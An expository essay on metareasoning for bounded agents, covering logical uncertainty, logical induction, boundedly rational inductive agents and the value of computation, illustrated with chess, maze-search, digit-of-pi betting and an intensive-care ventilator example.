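# Deciding whether a costly search will pay off when an agent's internal model is uncertain

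## What perfect sensing leaves uncertain

An agent that plans by calculation, whether a person or a program, has to decide how much to calculate before it acts. Philosophers and computer scientists use the term metareasoning for reasoning about which computations to run and when to stop. A computation here is a step of internal work that uses time or other resources and may change what the agent believes or chooses. The agent usually has to commit time to a computation before it knows what the result will be. This difficulty remains even in a game without hidden information, where better sensors would not help.

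A chess player who can see the whole position and knows the rules is considering sacrificing a knight to expose the opposing king. The player has about ten minutes to analyze the move, and each minute used now will be unavailable later in the game. The player knows the present state with certainty but still cannot tell whether the analysis would be worth the time, because three questions remain open.

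A chess player who can see the whole board may still be unsure whether their internal model is right. An internal model is an agent's representation of how its surroundings work, which it uses to plan. The player's model of the rules is exact, but their model of the opponent is a guess, since the opponent may decline a sacrificed knight or may have studied this very attack. A difference between what the model predicts and what happens is called a model error. Economists met the same problem in markets with only a few producers. Simon recounts in *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976) that Cournot saw that no such producer can pick its best output without assuming something about how the others will choose. Cournot assumed that each firm treats its competitors' quantities as fixed, and later economists proposed many other assumptions. A chess player can avoid part of the problem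 by always assuming the best reply, since a sacrifice that wins against every defence works whatever the opponent does. But a player who always assumes perfect defence will turn down attacks that would have beaten their actual opponent.

An agent can also be uncertain about what its model implies. Suppose the opponent is a program and the player has its code, so the model is exact. Whether the attack wins is then a settled fact, but the player has not worked through the tree of moves to find out. This uncertainty about what follows from things the agent already knows is computational uncertainty, which much of the literature calls logical uncertainty. *Logical Uncertainty*, an entry on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this work appeared, defines it as probabilistic uncertainty about the implications of beliefs. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute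 (MIRI), describes a reasoner who knows a programming language and a program but not the program's output.

The remaining uncertainty is about the player's own search, which might settle the matter in three minutes or use all ten and leave six lines half explored. This is a special case of computational uncertainty, at least for a program, because its running time on a given position follows from its code and the position. It deserves separate treatment because it affects whether to start searching at all, whereas uncertainty about whether the sacrifice wins affects which move to play. An agent can also know one without the other. Someone solving a puzzle captioned "mate in four" knows that a forced mate exists but has no idea how long finding the moves will take.

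Chess leaves much room for both. Simon reports that expert players seldom consider as many as 100 branches before a move, and otherwise rely on familiar patterns and a sense of when a move is good enough. When he wrote, strong amateurs still beat every chess program. Programs have since surpassed all human players, but they also search selectively, and nobody has solved the game from its opening position.

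### A maze with an exact map

Chess is a slightly impure example because doubts about the opponent mix with doubts about the calculation. A maze with a complete and accurate map has no opponent. Suppose an agent must enter at a gate, visit 20 marked rooms in any order, and leave by an exit, taking the shortest route it can. The walls don't move and every step has the predicted effect, so model error is zero.

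Finding the shortest path between any two rooms is quick, so the hard part is choosing the order in which to visit them. There are 20 × 19 × 18 × … × 1 possible orders, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. A machine that checked a billion of them each second would need about 77 years. The map determines the best route, but the agent does not know which route it is. This is a version of the travelling-salesman problem, which Simon uses to make the same point. Simon notes that the number of tours is finite, so checking them all would find the best one, but large problems have too many tours for any computer to check.

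Enumeration is one search strategy, or method for looking through possible plans or answers. Another is to build a table that stores the shortest route found so far for every set of rooms and each room that could come last in it, working from smaller sets to larger ones. With 20 rooms this takes roughly 100 million steps, less than a second on the same machine. With 40 rooms the table would need some 22 trillion entries, more than the memory of any ordinary computer can hold. A search strategy is a dead end if it will yield nothing useful within the resources the agent could use, so whether it is one depends on those resources as well as on the problem. Enumeration is a dead end at 20 rooms and the table is a dead end at 40, although both methods would eventually find the best route in either maze.

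The agent can work out in advance how long these two methods will take, but it can't do this for a third method. That method extends routes room by room and drops every partial route that is already longer than the best complete route found so far. It never discards the best route. It may finish almost at once on a favourable layout, but on an unfavourable one it drops very few routes and takes almost as long as checking them all. The running time depends on details of the maze that the agent has on its map but has not worked through, and often the only sure way to find out is to run the method. So even with a perfect map, the agent does not know the best route or how long its most promising method will take to find it.

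### Noise, chance and the limits of a model

AI textbooks usually classify uncertainty differently. In *Uncertainty*, a section of their textbook on computational agents, Poole and Mackworth distinguish uncertainty from sensing and uncertainty about the effects of actions. A world is fully observable if the agent can tell its state from what it senses, as in some board games, and partially observable if many states could produce the same stimuli, as when a doctor sees symptoms that fit several diseases. A world is deterministic if the prior state and the action determine the next state, and stochastic if they determine only a probability distribution over next states. The maze is fully observable and deterministic, so it contains no uncertainty of either kind. Poole and Mackworth treat limits on computation as a separate dimension.

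Chance in the effects of actions also differs from model error. A backgammon player who gives each face of a fair die a probability of one sixth has a correct model but still cannot predict the next roll, however many rolls they watch. If the die is loaded and the player does not know it, the model is wrong, but watching many rolls will correct it. Thinking longer does not reduce the uncertainty in either case, whereas it is the only way to reduce computational uncertainty.

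Where sensing ends and modelling begins depends partly on how one defines the state. Poole and Mackworth point out that one can redescribe a stochastic system as a deterministic one whose outcomes depend on some unobserved feature. Similarly, if the chess opponent's habits count as part of the state, the player no longer sees the whole state. Such a redescription doesn't help with the maze, because the agent has already observed everything that bears on the answer.

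*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the problems facing agents who are part of the world they reason about, describes an imaginary player, Alexei, who has only model uncertainty. Alexei plays a video game and can hold the entire game in his mind. He may not know which game he is playing, but he knows what every sequence of button presses would do in any given game, so he gathers information only to rule out games. The agent in the maze has the opposite problem, because it knows exactly which maze it is in but has yet to work out what follows from that. The survey's other character, Emmy, lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. She is smaller than it and cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it, so she has to cope with both a faulty model and unfinished calculations.

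For an agent like Emmy, the two interact. Testing a model against experience requires knowing what the model predicted, and working that out may take long calculation. LessWrong makes this point about Bayesian reasoning, the standard method for revising beliefs in light of evidence. Judging how probable some evidence is under a hypothesis requires knowing what the hypothesis implies. If the opponent answers the sacrifice with an unexpected move, the player can't tell from the surprise alone whether they misjudged the opponent or judged the opponent correctly but overlooked that the move was strong.

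An agent can also exchange uncertainty from unfinished calculation for uncertainty from model error, or the reverse. Simon and his colleagues once designed a rule for setting a factory's monthly production. An exact treatment would have required far too much computing, so they represented costs by a quadratic function, which made the best decision easy to calculate. They did not believe that real costs were quadratic, but they expected the best decision in the simplified model to be a good one in the factory. Simon says that somebody has to check this in every case. Other planners kept a detailed model to stay close to the facts and gave up looking for the best decision in it.

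### Savage's bet on a digit of pi

Standard decision theory does not allow for this kind of trade. Leonard Savage, who did much to build the theory, gave the classic illustration in 1967, in which a person must risk money on a remote digit of pi. The theory's postulates require people to act on the logical implications of everything they know, and the definition of pi implies all its digits. To comply, the person would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. *The Algorithmic Mind* (Icard, 2014) builds its account of metareasoning from this example.

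Suppose the prize for naming the right digit is $100, and the person treats the ten digits as equally likely (how anyone can assign probabilities to an unfinished calculation is a separate problem). A free guess is then worth $10 on average. If computing the digit costs $150, the person who computes it wins the prize but ends up $50 poorer. If it costs $30, computing leaves $70, which is better than guessing. A sensible bettor would want to know which case applies. Under the strict theory, the cost makes no difference to the decision, because an ideal agent already gives the correct digit a probability of 1. It would learn nothing from the computation and would have no reason to pay for it. Simon makes the same observation about an omniscient being, which knows the consequences as soon as it has the premises and so faces no questions of computational efficiency.

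Icard finds two problems in the example. The first is how to describe the beliefs of someone who knows enough to work out the digit but does not know it. The second, which he considers more pressing, is how to compare ways of deliberating. The bettor can guess, compute the digit, or first think about which of those would be better. Savage suspected that this last option leads to an endless regress.

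The philosopher Ian Hacking, replying in the same journal issue, called the problem behind the bet about pi "entirely general", since it concerns logical consequence as such. In his own example, from ordinary scientific work, researchers often estimate a quantity by random sampling because calculating it exactly would take too long. In Icard's version, the exact answer takes a week and a reasonable estimate takes several hours. A researcher who accepts the estimate and moves on to the next task is behaving sensibly, and a theory on which this is irrational fails to account for the time and effort that thinking takes.

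### Choosing what to compute

Logic helps no more than decision theory in choosing what to calculate. Turing (1950) observed that the rules of logic permit a very large number of next steps at each stage of an argument. He wrote that the choices among them "make the difference between a brilliant and a footling reasoner"; both reason soundly, but the footling one wastes effort on trifles. He suggested that a machine could follow rules about which steps to take, such as not using a method once another has proved quicker. A teacher might supply some of these rules, and the machine might infer others from experience.

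A puzzle that Turing used a few paragraphs later, while discussing random search, shows how much the choice can matter. The task is to find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits, and only 81 qualifies. Counting upwards from 51 reaches it on the 31st try. Drawing numbers at random, without keeping track of earlier draws, takes 149 tries on average. A reasoner who notices that the answer must be a perfect square tries 64, then 81. None of the three makes a logical mistake. Turing added that a systematic search may first have to cross an enormous block without any solutions. A searcher inside such a block keeps failing, just as it would if no solution existed.

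An agent with unlimited time could ignore all this and try everything, but a bounded agent has limited time, memory and computing power. The definition on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI alignment research, also includes an outside world that keeps moving while the agent deliberates, an environment too large for it to simulate in full, and noisy sensors, which the chess and maze examples set aside. *Computational Limits*, another section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook, points out that it is little use to spend ten minutes working out what would have been the best thing to do ten minutes ago.

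The same section includes a stylised example in which the agent's best plan improves as it thinks, while delay reduces its payoff by a fixed amount per unit of time. With the curves as drawn, the agent should think for about 2.5 units and then act, and after 4.3 units it would have done better to go with its first guess. Finding the stopping point this way requires knowing both curves, but the agent usually does not know how much its plan would improve with a little more reasoning, and estimating that leaves less time for the reasoning itself.

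The chess player faces this choice throughout the ten minutes. It can continue its current line of analysis, switch to another search strategy or candidate move, or play the best move it has found. Continuing makes sense if the analysis is about to reach a conclusion that could change the move, but wastes time if the line is a dead end. At minute eight, the unfinished analysis of a winning sacrifice can look much like that of a losing one, so the player has to estimate how likely the next few minutes are to change its move and how useful they would be later in the game.

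## Probabilities for calculations not yet done

At minute eight, the chess player needs a probability that the unfinished analysis will reach a verdict in the time left. If the player is a program, its code and the position determine the answer, and ordinary probability theory then allows only the values 0 and 1. This follows from the rule that if A implies B, B must be at least as probable as A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies the rule to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, it is a theorem, and every statement implies a theorem, so anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must also be certain of the digit. If the claim is false, its negation is a theorem, so the claim must have probability 0.

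Some forecasts about a search can be settled by computation alone. One example is the claim that a maze-solving method that drops partial routes once they grow too long will solve a particular 20-room maze within a billion steps. Running the program for a billion steps would prove or refute the claim. The standard rules of probability require an agent to assign 1 to any claim that can be proved from what it knows and 0 to any that can be refuted. An agent that obeyed them could therefore never be unsure whether the search would succeed, even before running the program. Philosophers call this idealisation logical omniscience, because the agent already knows everything that follows from what it knows.

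The usual defence of the probability rules is that anyone who breaks them is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look acceptable but together lose money for certain. Garrabrant and colleagues recount the philosopher Ellery Eells's objection that this standard is too demanding. A bookmaker can guarantee a profit by knowing just one logical fact that the other person doesn't. For 70 cents, someone who has run the maze program and seen it fail can sell the agent a bet that pays $1 if the program succeeds. The agent is sure to lose, but only because the bookmaker has done more of the calculation.

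Omniscience can even be contradictory. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes an agent that can take a sure payment of 1/2 or an alternative that pays 1 if the agent's own program picks the sure payment, and 0 otherwise. An omniscient agent with a deterministic program would know which option it was going to take. If it were going to take the sure payment, the alternative would pay 1, which is more. If it were going to take the alternative, that option would pay 0, which is less than the sure payment. So no such agent can know all the payoffs and also choose the best one.

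### Beliefs that change through thought alone

In his 1967 reply to Savage, Hacking relaxed the rule that B must be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B, so that it applies only once the agent has worked out the implication. Until then, an agent can be certain of the maze and the program's code but only 70% confident that the program will finish in time. Garrabrant and colleagues regard their own approach as close to Hacking's in spirit, but they point out that relaxing the rule does not settle which probability the agent should hold before doing the derivation. The relaxed rule allows 1% or 99% as well as 70%.

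The statistician I. J. Good used the term dynamic probability for a probability that can change through thinking, without any new observation. His 1977 paper applied the idea to computer chess. The position stays the same while a program calculates, but its probability that a sacrifice wins might rise from 50% to 70% when it finds a strong continuation, then fall to 40% when it finds a better defence.

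Russell and Wefald argue that probabilities for calculations not yet done cannot obey the standard axioms of probability, in a passage quoted in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda. Obeying the axioms itself takes computation. For example, two logically equivalent statements must have the same probability, but finding out that they are equivalent may be as hard as working out whether either is true. ARCHES objects that later attempts to axiomatise bounded rationality still apply ordinary probability to the outputs of unfinished computations.

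Good had already explained why an agent would want such numbers. According to *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995), in 1971 he distinguished type I rationality, which is perfect rationality, from type II rationality, which takes into account the time and effort of thinking. He also discussed chess programs as a possible application. A program that weighs the time and effort of further analysis needs an estimate of what that analysis will find.

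Icard treats a computation as a question the agent asks itself, just as an observation is a question it asks of nature. One of his examples, taken from the logician Johan van Benthem, is a waiter who brings three dishes to a table of three. The waiter has to ask the guests who ordered the first two dishes, but can work out who ordered the third. The answer to either kind of question can change what the waiter should do next. Icard can therefore analyse metareasoning with the tools decision theorists use to decide whether an observation is worth making.

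To explain where the probabilities come from, Icard proposes that people draw inferences by sampling, and that a person's degree of belief is their tendency to produce one sample rather than another. A chess player might imagine ten ways the game could continue after the sacrifice and win in seven of them. That gives a rough probability of 70% with a small fraction of the effort of a full analysis. The estimate will mislead the player if the continuations that come to mind easily are not typical of those the opponent would choose.

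### Prices on unproved statements

Logical induction, the method Garrabrant and colleagues developed at MIRI, gives a fuller answer to the question Hacking left open. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about what programs will do, and revises them day by day. The construction has four parts.

The reasoner has a slow but reliable source of theorems. By day *n*, for example, the source might have produced every theorem of Peano arithmetic (a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most *n* characters. The reasoner can use these theorems, but it aims to assign good probabilities to statements long before their proofs arrive.

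Each day, the reasoner also sets prices for shares in statements. A share is worth $1 if its statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents represents a probability of 70%. The reasoner has to buy and sell at these prices.

The buyers and sellers are programs called traders. Each day, a trader receives the day's number and all the prices so far, and it places orders. Its computing time may grow no faster than some polynomial in the day's number, such as *n*² or *n*³. Its orders must also vary continuously with the prices. Suppose a statement is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. Buyers profit below 50 cents, and sellers profit at 50 cents or above. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would profit at every price, but one whose orders change gradually must pass through a price at which it does neither.

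The last part is a definition of exploitation. Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem is proved on day 10, the trader has spent $5 on shares worth $10. It never risked more than $5, and its profit grows by 50 cents every day after that, without limit. In general, a trader exploits the reasoner if its possible losses stay within some fixed bound while its possible gains do not, across all assignments of truth values that the theorems proved so far don't rule out. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader within the limit on computing time can exploit it. This test is weaker than the Dutch book test because the reasoner has to withstand only schemes that can be worked out with limited computing time.

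Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can meet this standard. Their algorithm combines the traders into one firm, adding more each day and giving each a budget. It then searches for prices at which the firm can make at most a tiny profit.

Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general. Running the program proves it for any single input, but takes longer as the inputs grow. A logical inductor eventually assigns a probability near 1 to the claim about input *n* by day *n*, perhaps centuries before the run would finish. If its price kept falling short, a trader could repeatedly buy a share, wait for the proof and collect the dollar, which the standard rules out. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

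When there is no pattern to find, a logical inductor learns how often each outcome occurs. If remote digits of pi are as hard to predict as they seem, it eventually assigns a probability of about 10% to each claim that such a digit is a 7.

Suppose an agent meets a series of searches that will never end, but it cannot prove this about any of them. A logical inductor can never become certain that they will run forever, but it learns to give a probability near 0 to the claim that the next one will end within any time limit that a program can compute. This holds only if an efficient program can list the searches in order, so it does not help with a single unfamiliar search.

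A logical inductor's current probabilities also come to match its current expectations of its later ones. A chess player who gives the sacrifice a 60% chance of winning, but expects ten more minutes of thought to raise this to 80%, should already give it 80%. More thought may still move the estimate a long way in either direction, so the player may want to keep thinking to find out which.

### Guarantees without a deadline

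These results hold in the limit, and none of them establishes when the probabilities will become good. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if all its probabilities on day 23 are changed to 0, so an agent deciding on day 23 whether to search cannot rely on these results.

A better algorithm cannot supply a general deadline either. Suppose a program could calculate, for any provable statement and any level of confidence below 100%, a day after which the inductor's probability would stay above that level. One could then find out whether any statement is provable by searching in parallel for a proof and for a level of confidence that the probability has failed to reach by its deadline. One of the searches must succeed, because the probability of an unprovable statement settles below 1. But no program can decide provability for every statement of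 arithmetic, so no program can calculate the deadlines.

Logical induction also doesn't choose what to compute. Garrabrant and colleagues say their algorithm does not "think about what to think about" and uses its resources inefficiently. The chess player wants a good probability for one line of play within two minutes, and has no use for better probabilities about arithmetic in general. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* similarly objects that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner will need for a task.

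### Testing whatever promises more

Oesterheld and colleagues start from choices instead of beliefs. They say an agent can't simply take a logical inductor's probabilities and choose the option with the highest expected payoff, because this requires sound beliefs about what would happen if the agent took an option that it will not take. Choosing at random some of the time would avoid the problem, but they do not think rationality should require it.

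In this theory, an agent faces an endless series of decisions. Each time, it picks an option, estimates the reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It never learns the reward the other options would have given. The agent also has a set of hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a simple program that recommends an option and gives a figure for its reward, called a promise.

A boundedly rational inductive agent meets two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps predicting more reward than the agent estimates, the agent must have evidence for rejecting it. To get this evidence, the agent follows the hypothesis's recommendation in some rounds and keeps a running total of the actual rewards minus the predicted ones. It may keep rejecting the hypothesis only if this total falls without limit.

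A repeated bet on digits, adapted from an example by Oesterheld and colleagues, shows how the conditions work together. In each round, the agent can take a sure amount or a bet that pays $1 if a certain binary digit of pi is 1, and nothing if it is 0. The position of the digit doubles each round, so the agent soon cannot calculate the digit in time. The sure amount alternates between 30 and 60 cents. If the digits behave like coin tosses, the bet is worth 50 cents, and the best policy is to bet in the 30-cent rounds and take the sure amount in the others, which earns an average of 55 cents a round.

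Suppose the agent at first always takes the sure amount. It earns only 45 cents a round, but its estimates are exactly right, so it meets the condition on estimates. Now add the hypothesis "take the bet and expect 49 cents". In the 30-cent rounds, this is more than the agent expects, so the agent has to test the hypothesis. The trials pay 50 cents on average, one cent more than predicted, so after 10,000 of them the record should stand at about +$100. Bad luck can easily lower that by $50 or more, but the record will not fall without limit. The agent therefore has to raise its estimate for these rounds to at least 49 cents. It must also expect at least 60 cents in the other rounds, because the hypothesis "take the sure amount and expect exactly that" is always correct. To earn what it now expects, the agent must bet in nearly all the 30-cent rounds and take the sure amount in nearly all the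 others. Further hypotheses that predict 49.9 cents, 49.99 cents and so on push its estimate for the 30-cent rounds up to the bet's average of 50 cents.

By contrast, the agent can reject a hypothesis that overestimates its reward. Suppose a hypothesis recommends betting in the 60-cent rounds and predicts a reward of 90 cents. Each trial falls 40 cents short on average, so after 100 trials the record is around −$40 and the agent can reject the hypothesis. The agent must still test it occasionally, because the record must keep falling. Each trial costs about 10 cents compared with taking the sure 60, but the agent can space the trials further and further apart, so the cost per round shrinks towards zero.

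The tests are necessary because the agent sees only the results of what it chooses. If it gave up on the bet after two early zeros, it would never find out that this was a mistake. The same could happen to an agent that chooses between a rough route through a maze and a minute's search for a better one. If the first few searches fail and the agent stops searching, it will get no further evidence that could correct its low estimate of the method.

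Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent with an auction. In each round, every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its funds. The highest bidder pays its bid, chooses the agent's action and receives the actual reward, so a hypothesis that regularly promises too much runs out of money. Every hypothesis also gets small allowances that add up without limit, so even a bankrupt one can eventually bid again. The total allowance per round shrinks to zero, which keeps the agent from overestimating its rewards in the long run. The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, except in trivial cases, the same amount is not enough.

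The theory has the same weakness as logical induction. The agent has to learn to treat remote digits as coin tosses, but it need not do so at the start. Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory could tell an agent how best to use, say, ten hours of computing on any given problem. Their agent also tries to maximize only the reward for the present decision. For the theory to account for the time used in a chess game, someone would have to subtract the value of that time from the reward.

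### Similar problems

It is hard to judge whether a 70% forecast for a single maze is correct, since the program will either finish in time or not. One answer is to judge the forecaster over many cases. A forecaster is calibrated if about 70% of the claims to which it gives a probability of 70% are true, and likewise for other probabilities. Logical inductors are calibrated in this sense in the long run, provided that the proportion of true claims converges.

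Calibration alone is a weak requirement. Suppose an agent has tried its program on 100 mazes with 20 rooms each. The program finished within a minute on 45 of the 50 mazes with evenly spread rooms and 25 of the 50 with tightly clustered rooms, or 70 mazes overall. If future mazes follow the same pattern, a forecast of 70% for every maze is calibrated, and so is a forecast of 90% for even layouts and 50% for clustered ones. Only the second helps the agent decide which mazes to search. Garrabrant and colleagues add that a forecaster can cheat, for example by giving 80% to claims it is sure of in order to raise the success rate of its 80% forecasts. They therefore also prove a stronger property, roughly that no efficient method can find a predictable bias in a logical inductor's probabilities, again provided that the proportions converge.

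A good forecaster can also look badly calibrated when cases are not independent. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine claims that come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where the parity of a single remote digit of pi decides the truth of a whole block. Someone who cannot predict the digits should give the claims in each new block a probability of 50%. But the fourth block contains 1,000 of the first 1,111 claims, so after four blocks at least 90% of the claims have turned out the same way. Mazes by one designer, all with the same hidden difficulty, could similarly distort an agent's record. Logical inductors avoid lasting bias even on such sequences if they learn each outcome before forecasting the next. An agent that abandons its searches early often lacks this feedback, because it doesn't find out whether they would have succeeded.

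These estimates depend on which past cases count as similar, which philosophers call the reference class problem. If the agent's next maze has clustered rooms, its record suggests a 70% chance of success based on all 20-room mazes, but 50% based on clustered ones. Perhaps only four of the clustered mazes also had the exit far from the gate, as this one does, and the program finished three of them, which suggests 75%. Narrower classes resemble the new maze more closely but contain fewer cases. If the agent keeps adding details, the class will eventually contain only the new maze. The success rate is then either 0 or 1, as in ordinary probability theory, and the agent can't tell which without running the program.

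Limits on an agent's computation suggest when to stop narrowing a reference class. Garrabrant and colleagues call a sequence of claims pseudorandom if the proportion of true claims is the same in every infinite subsequence that a suitably efficient procedure can pick out. By analogy, a reference class is narrow enough if no feature that the agent can quickly compute divides it into groups with different success rates. The class of all 20-room mazes fails this test, because the agent can easily check whether the rooms are clustered. The class of clustered mazes may be narrow enough for one agent but not for a faster one that can check more features. With only four cases, neither agent can tell whether the distance to the exit affects the success rate. A feature that takes most of a minute to compute is also little help in deciding whether to begin a one-minute search.

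## What a computation is worth before it is run

To decide whether to analyse the sacrifice, the chess player needs to know how much the analysis would improve their move and whether that improvement would justify the time. The probability that the analysis will finish, or that it will favour the sacrifice, is not enough on its own.

Suppose move A is worth 50 points and a player estimates that move B, a sacrifice, is worth 45. A long analysis would show whether B is really worth 25 or 65, which are equally likely. These average 45, so the player does not expect the analysis to raise the estimate of B on average. Without the analysis, the player chooses A and gets 50. With it, they choose A if B is worth 25 and B if it is worth 65, which brings 57.5 on average. The analysis improves the decision by 7.5 points, so it is worth doing if the time it takes is worth less than that to the player.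 If B could only be worth 41 or 49, the analysis would still remove all doubt about B, but it would be worthless because the player would choose A either way.

This way of valuing a calculation comes from decision analysis. In 1966 Ronald Howard worked out how much a decision maker should pay for a piece of information before seeing it. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) credits Matheson with extending the idea from information to computation in 1968. Good independently proposed using it to control chess search in the same year.

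### The formula

Horvitz's *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987) separates two parts of the value of running a reasoning procedure. The first is the expected utility of the best action the agent can identify. The second is the loss caused by the reasoning itself, such as the harm a delay might do to a patient. The net value of further computation is the increase in expected utility minus the added loss.

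Russell and Wefald developed this into a general theory in their 1991 book *Do the Right Thing*. In slightly simplified notation, the value of a computation S is

V(S) = E[max(u′₁, …, u′ₖ)] − max(u₁, …, uₖ) − C(S)

Here u₁ to uₖ are the agent's current estimates of the values of its *k* options, and u′₁ to u′ₖ are the estimates it will have after running S. E is the average over all possible results of S, weighted by their probabilities. C(S) is the cost of running S, in the same units as the estimates. For the analysis of B, the formula gives 57.5 − 50 − C(S).

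*Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3* (Liu, 1999) summarizes the derivation from the book. Russell and Wefald start with the utility of the situation after the agent has both computed and acted. To separate the loss from time spent thinking from the value of the action, they assume that thinking only uses up time, and that a given delay reduces utility by the same amount whichever action follows. The simplest version also assumes that the agent acts as soon as S is done. Since the agent doesn't know the true utilities, it has to use its own estimates. It should then keep running the computation with the highest value until none has a positive value, and take the action that looks best.

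A computation can be valuable even when it lowers the player's expected score. Suppose the player could analyze A instead of B, and A's 50 points are an average of 40 and 60. If the analysis shows that A is worth 40, the player switches to B and expects 45 points, less than they expected before. But without the analysis they would have played A and scored 40, so they gain 5 points. This happens half the time, so analyzing A is worth 2.5 points before accounting for the time it takes. If both analyses take equally long, the player should analyze B first.

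Real estimates can usually take more than two values. Russell (2013), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, a paper first presented in 1990, gives the expected benefit of analyzing a move other than the current favourite as

∫ p(x)(x − α) dx, taken over all x above α

where α is the value of the favourite and p(x) is the probability density of the other move's new estimate. Results below α do not count because they leave the choice unchanged.

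In some important cases, the harm from delay depends on which action follows. Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, consider a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. She needs a mechanical ventilator quickly if she is in respiratory failure, but if she isn't, the ventilator may keep her in hospital for a long time and expose her to pneumonia. A program uses a network of 37 medical variables to calculate upper and lower bounds on the probability of respiratory failure. The bounds move closer together as the program runs, and in a typical case on a computer of the time, the gap halved about every 36 seconds.

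Suppose the ventilator is the better choice whenever the probability of respiratory failure is above 40%. While the program's bounds on that probability are 20% and 90%, further computation could change the decision. Once they reach 50% and 80%, it can't, and the program should recommend the ventilator immediately. Horvitz and colleagues found in tests that a bound could cross the decision threshold well before the calculation finished. Delay hurts this patient only if she needs the ventilator, so the program has to lower the value it assigns to late treatment rather than subtract a fixed penalty for each second. This also shifts the 40% threshold as time passes.

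### Computations that cannot change the move

A game-playing program can use the formula to skip much of its search. Suppose move A is worth more than 30 points to the player, who then finds a reply to move B that would leave them with only 30. The opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the player, so examining more replies cannot raise B's value. Further analysis of B is worth nothing because B cannot overtake A. Alpha-beta search, the standard method for chess programs at the time, already skipped many positions for this reason. Russell derived such rules from the value of computation and extended them to programs that examine replies one at a time.

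A move whose replies have looked harmless so far is harder to judge. Suppose the player has checked three of the opponent's ten replies, and each of the other seven has an independent 10% chance of refuting the move. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. If the player estimated the move's value from the worst of the three checked replies, the estimate would therefore be too high, and the player could predict that it would fall as more replies were checked. Russell's program avoids this by using the expected value of the worst reply among all ten.

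Russell tested the program at the board game Othello against an alpha-beta program that used the same method to evaluate positions. When the alpha-beta program searched two moves deep, counting each side's moves separately, each program won eight games. When it searched six moves deep, Russell's program won six games to two and examined about 76,000 positions, while its opponent examined 4.6 million. Eight games are too few to establish which program played better. The sixtyfold difference in positions is much less likely to be due to luck, although the position counts don't include the time Russell's program spent calculating which positions to examine.

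### When one step is not enough

The simple formula treats every computation as the last one before acting, so an analysis that helps only in combination with another can look worthless.

Suppose A is still worth 50 and the player still estimates B at 45, but B's true value depends separately on whether the opponent can trap the attacking knight and whether the opponent will lose a pawn. Answering each question takes one step of analysis, and the answer is equally likely to add 4 points to B or subtract 4.

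Answering the knight question alone would move the estimate of B to 49 or 41. The player would choose A in both cases, so the step has no benefit under the formula. The same is true of the pawn question. A player who looks only one step ahead therefore plays A at once, even if analysis takes almost no time.

A better plan is to answer the knight question first and go on to the pawn question only if the answer is favourable. If it is unfavourable, B can be worth at most 45, so the player stops. If it is favourable, B is worth 49, and answering the pawn question has an even chance of raising it to 53. B therefore reaches 53 a quarter of the time, which is 3 points better than A, so the average gain is 0.75 points. The plan takes one step half the time and two steps the other half, or 1.5 on average, so it is worthwhile if the penalty per step is below 0.5 points. Always answering both questions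 would give the same average gain but take two steps, so the penalty would have to be below 0.375 points per step.

In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald (1989) acknowledge that the single-step assumption is "untenable in general". Even so, the Othello program they describe soundly beat alpha-beta search while examining far fewer positions.

### Choosing a whole sequence of computations

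Hay and colleagues state the full problem as a Markov decision process, a model of sequential decisions in which each action leads to new states with known probabilities. A state is the list of computation results so far, which determines what the agent believes about its options. In each state the agent can run another computation at a fixed cost *c*, or stop. When it stops, it takes the option with the highest expected value and receives that value. A policy is a rule for what to do in every state. Its value is the expected value of the option the agent finally takes, minus *c* times the expected number of computations.

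An agent can solve a small problem like this by working backwards. Stopping is worth 50 whether B is at 49 or 41. If B is at 49, answering the pawn question is worth 51.5 − *c*, but if B is at 41, answering it cannot help. Starting with the knight question is therefore worth the average of 51.5 − *c* and 50, minus *c* for answering the knight question. This equals 50.75 − 1.5*c*, which is more than 50 when *c* is below 0.5.

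Hay and colleagues prove that looking one step ahead never leads an agent to continue when it should stop. If a single computation is worth running on its own, the best policy also continues, though it may choose a different computation. But looking one step ahead can lead an agent to stop when it should continue, as the knight and pawn example shows. An agent can safely stop under the one-step rule only if it would also stop under that rule in every state it could still reach. In the example, an agent using the rule stops at the beginning, but with B at 49 it would continue if each step deducted less than 1.5 points.

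The value of perfect information also limits how much computing can be worthwhile. Under the best policy, the expected number of computations is at most this value divided by *c*. Perfect information about B would be worth 0.75 points, so if each step deducts 0.3 points, the player should take at most 2.5 steps on average, and the best plan takes 1.5.

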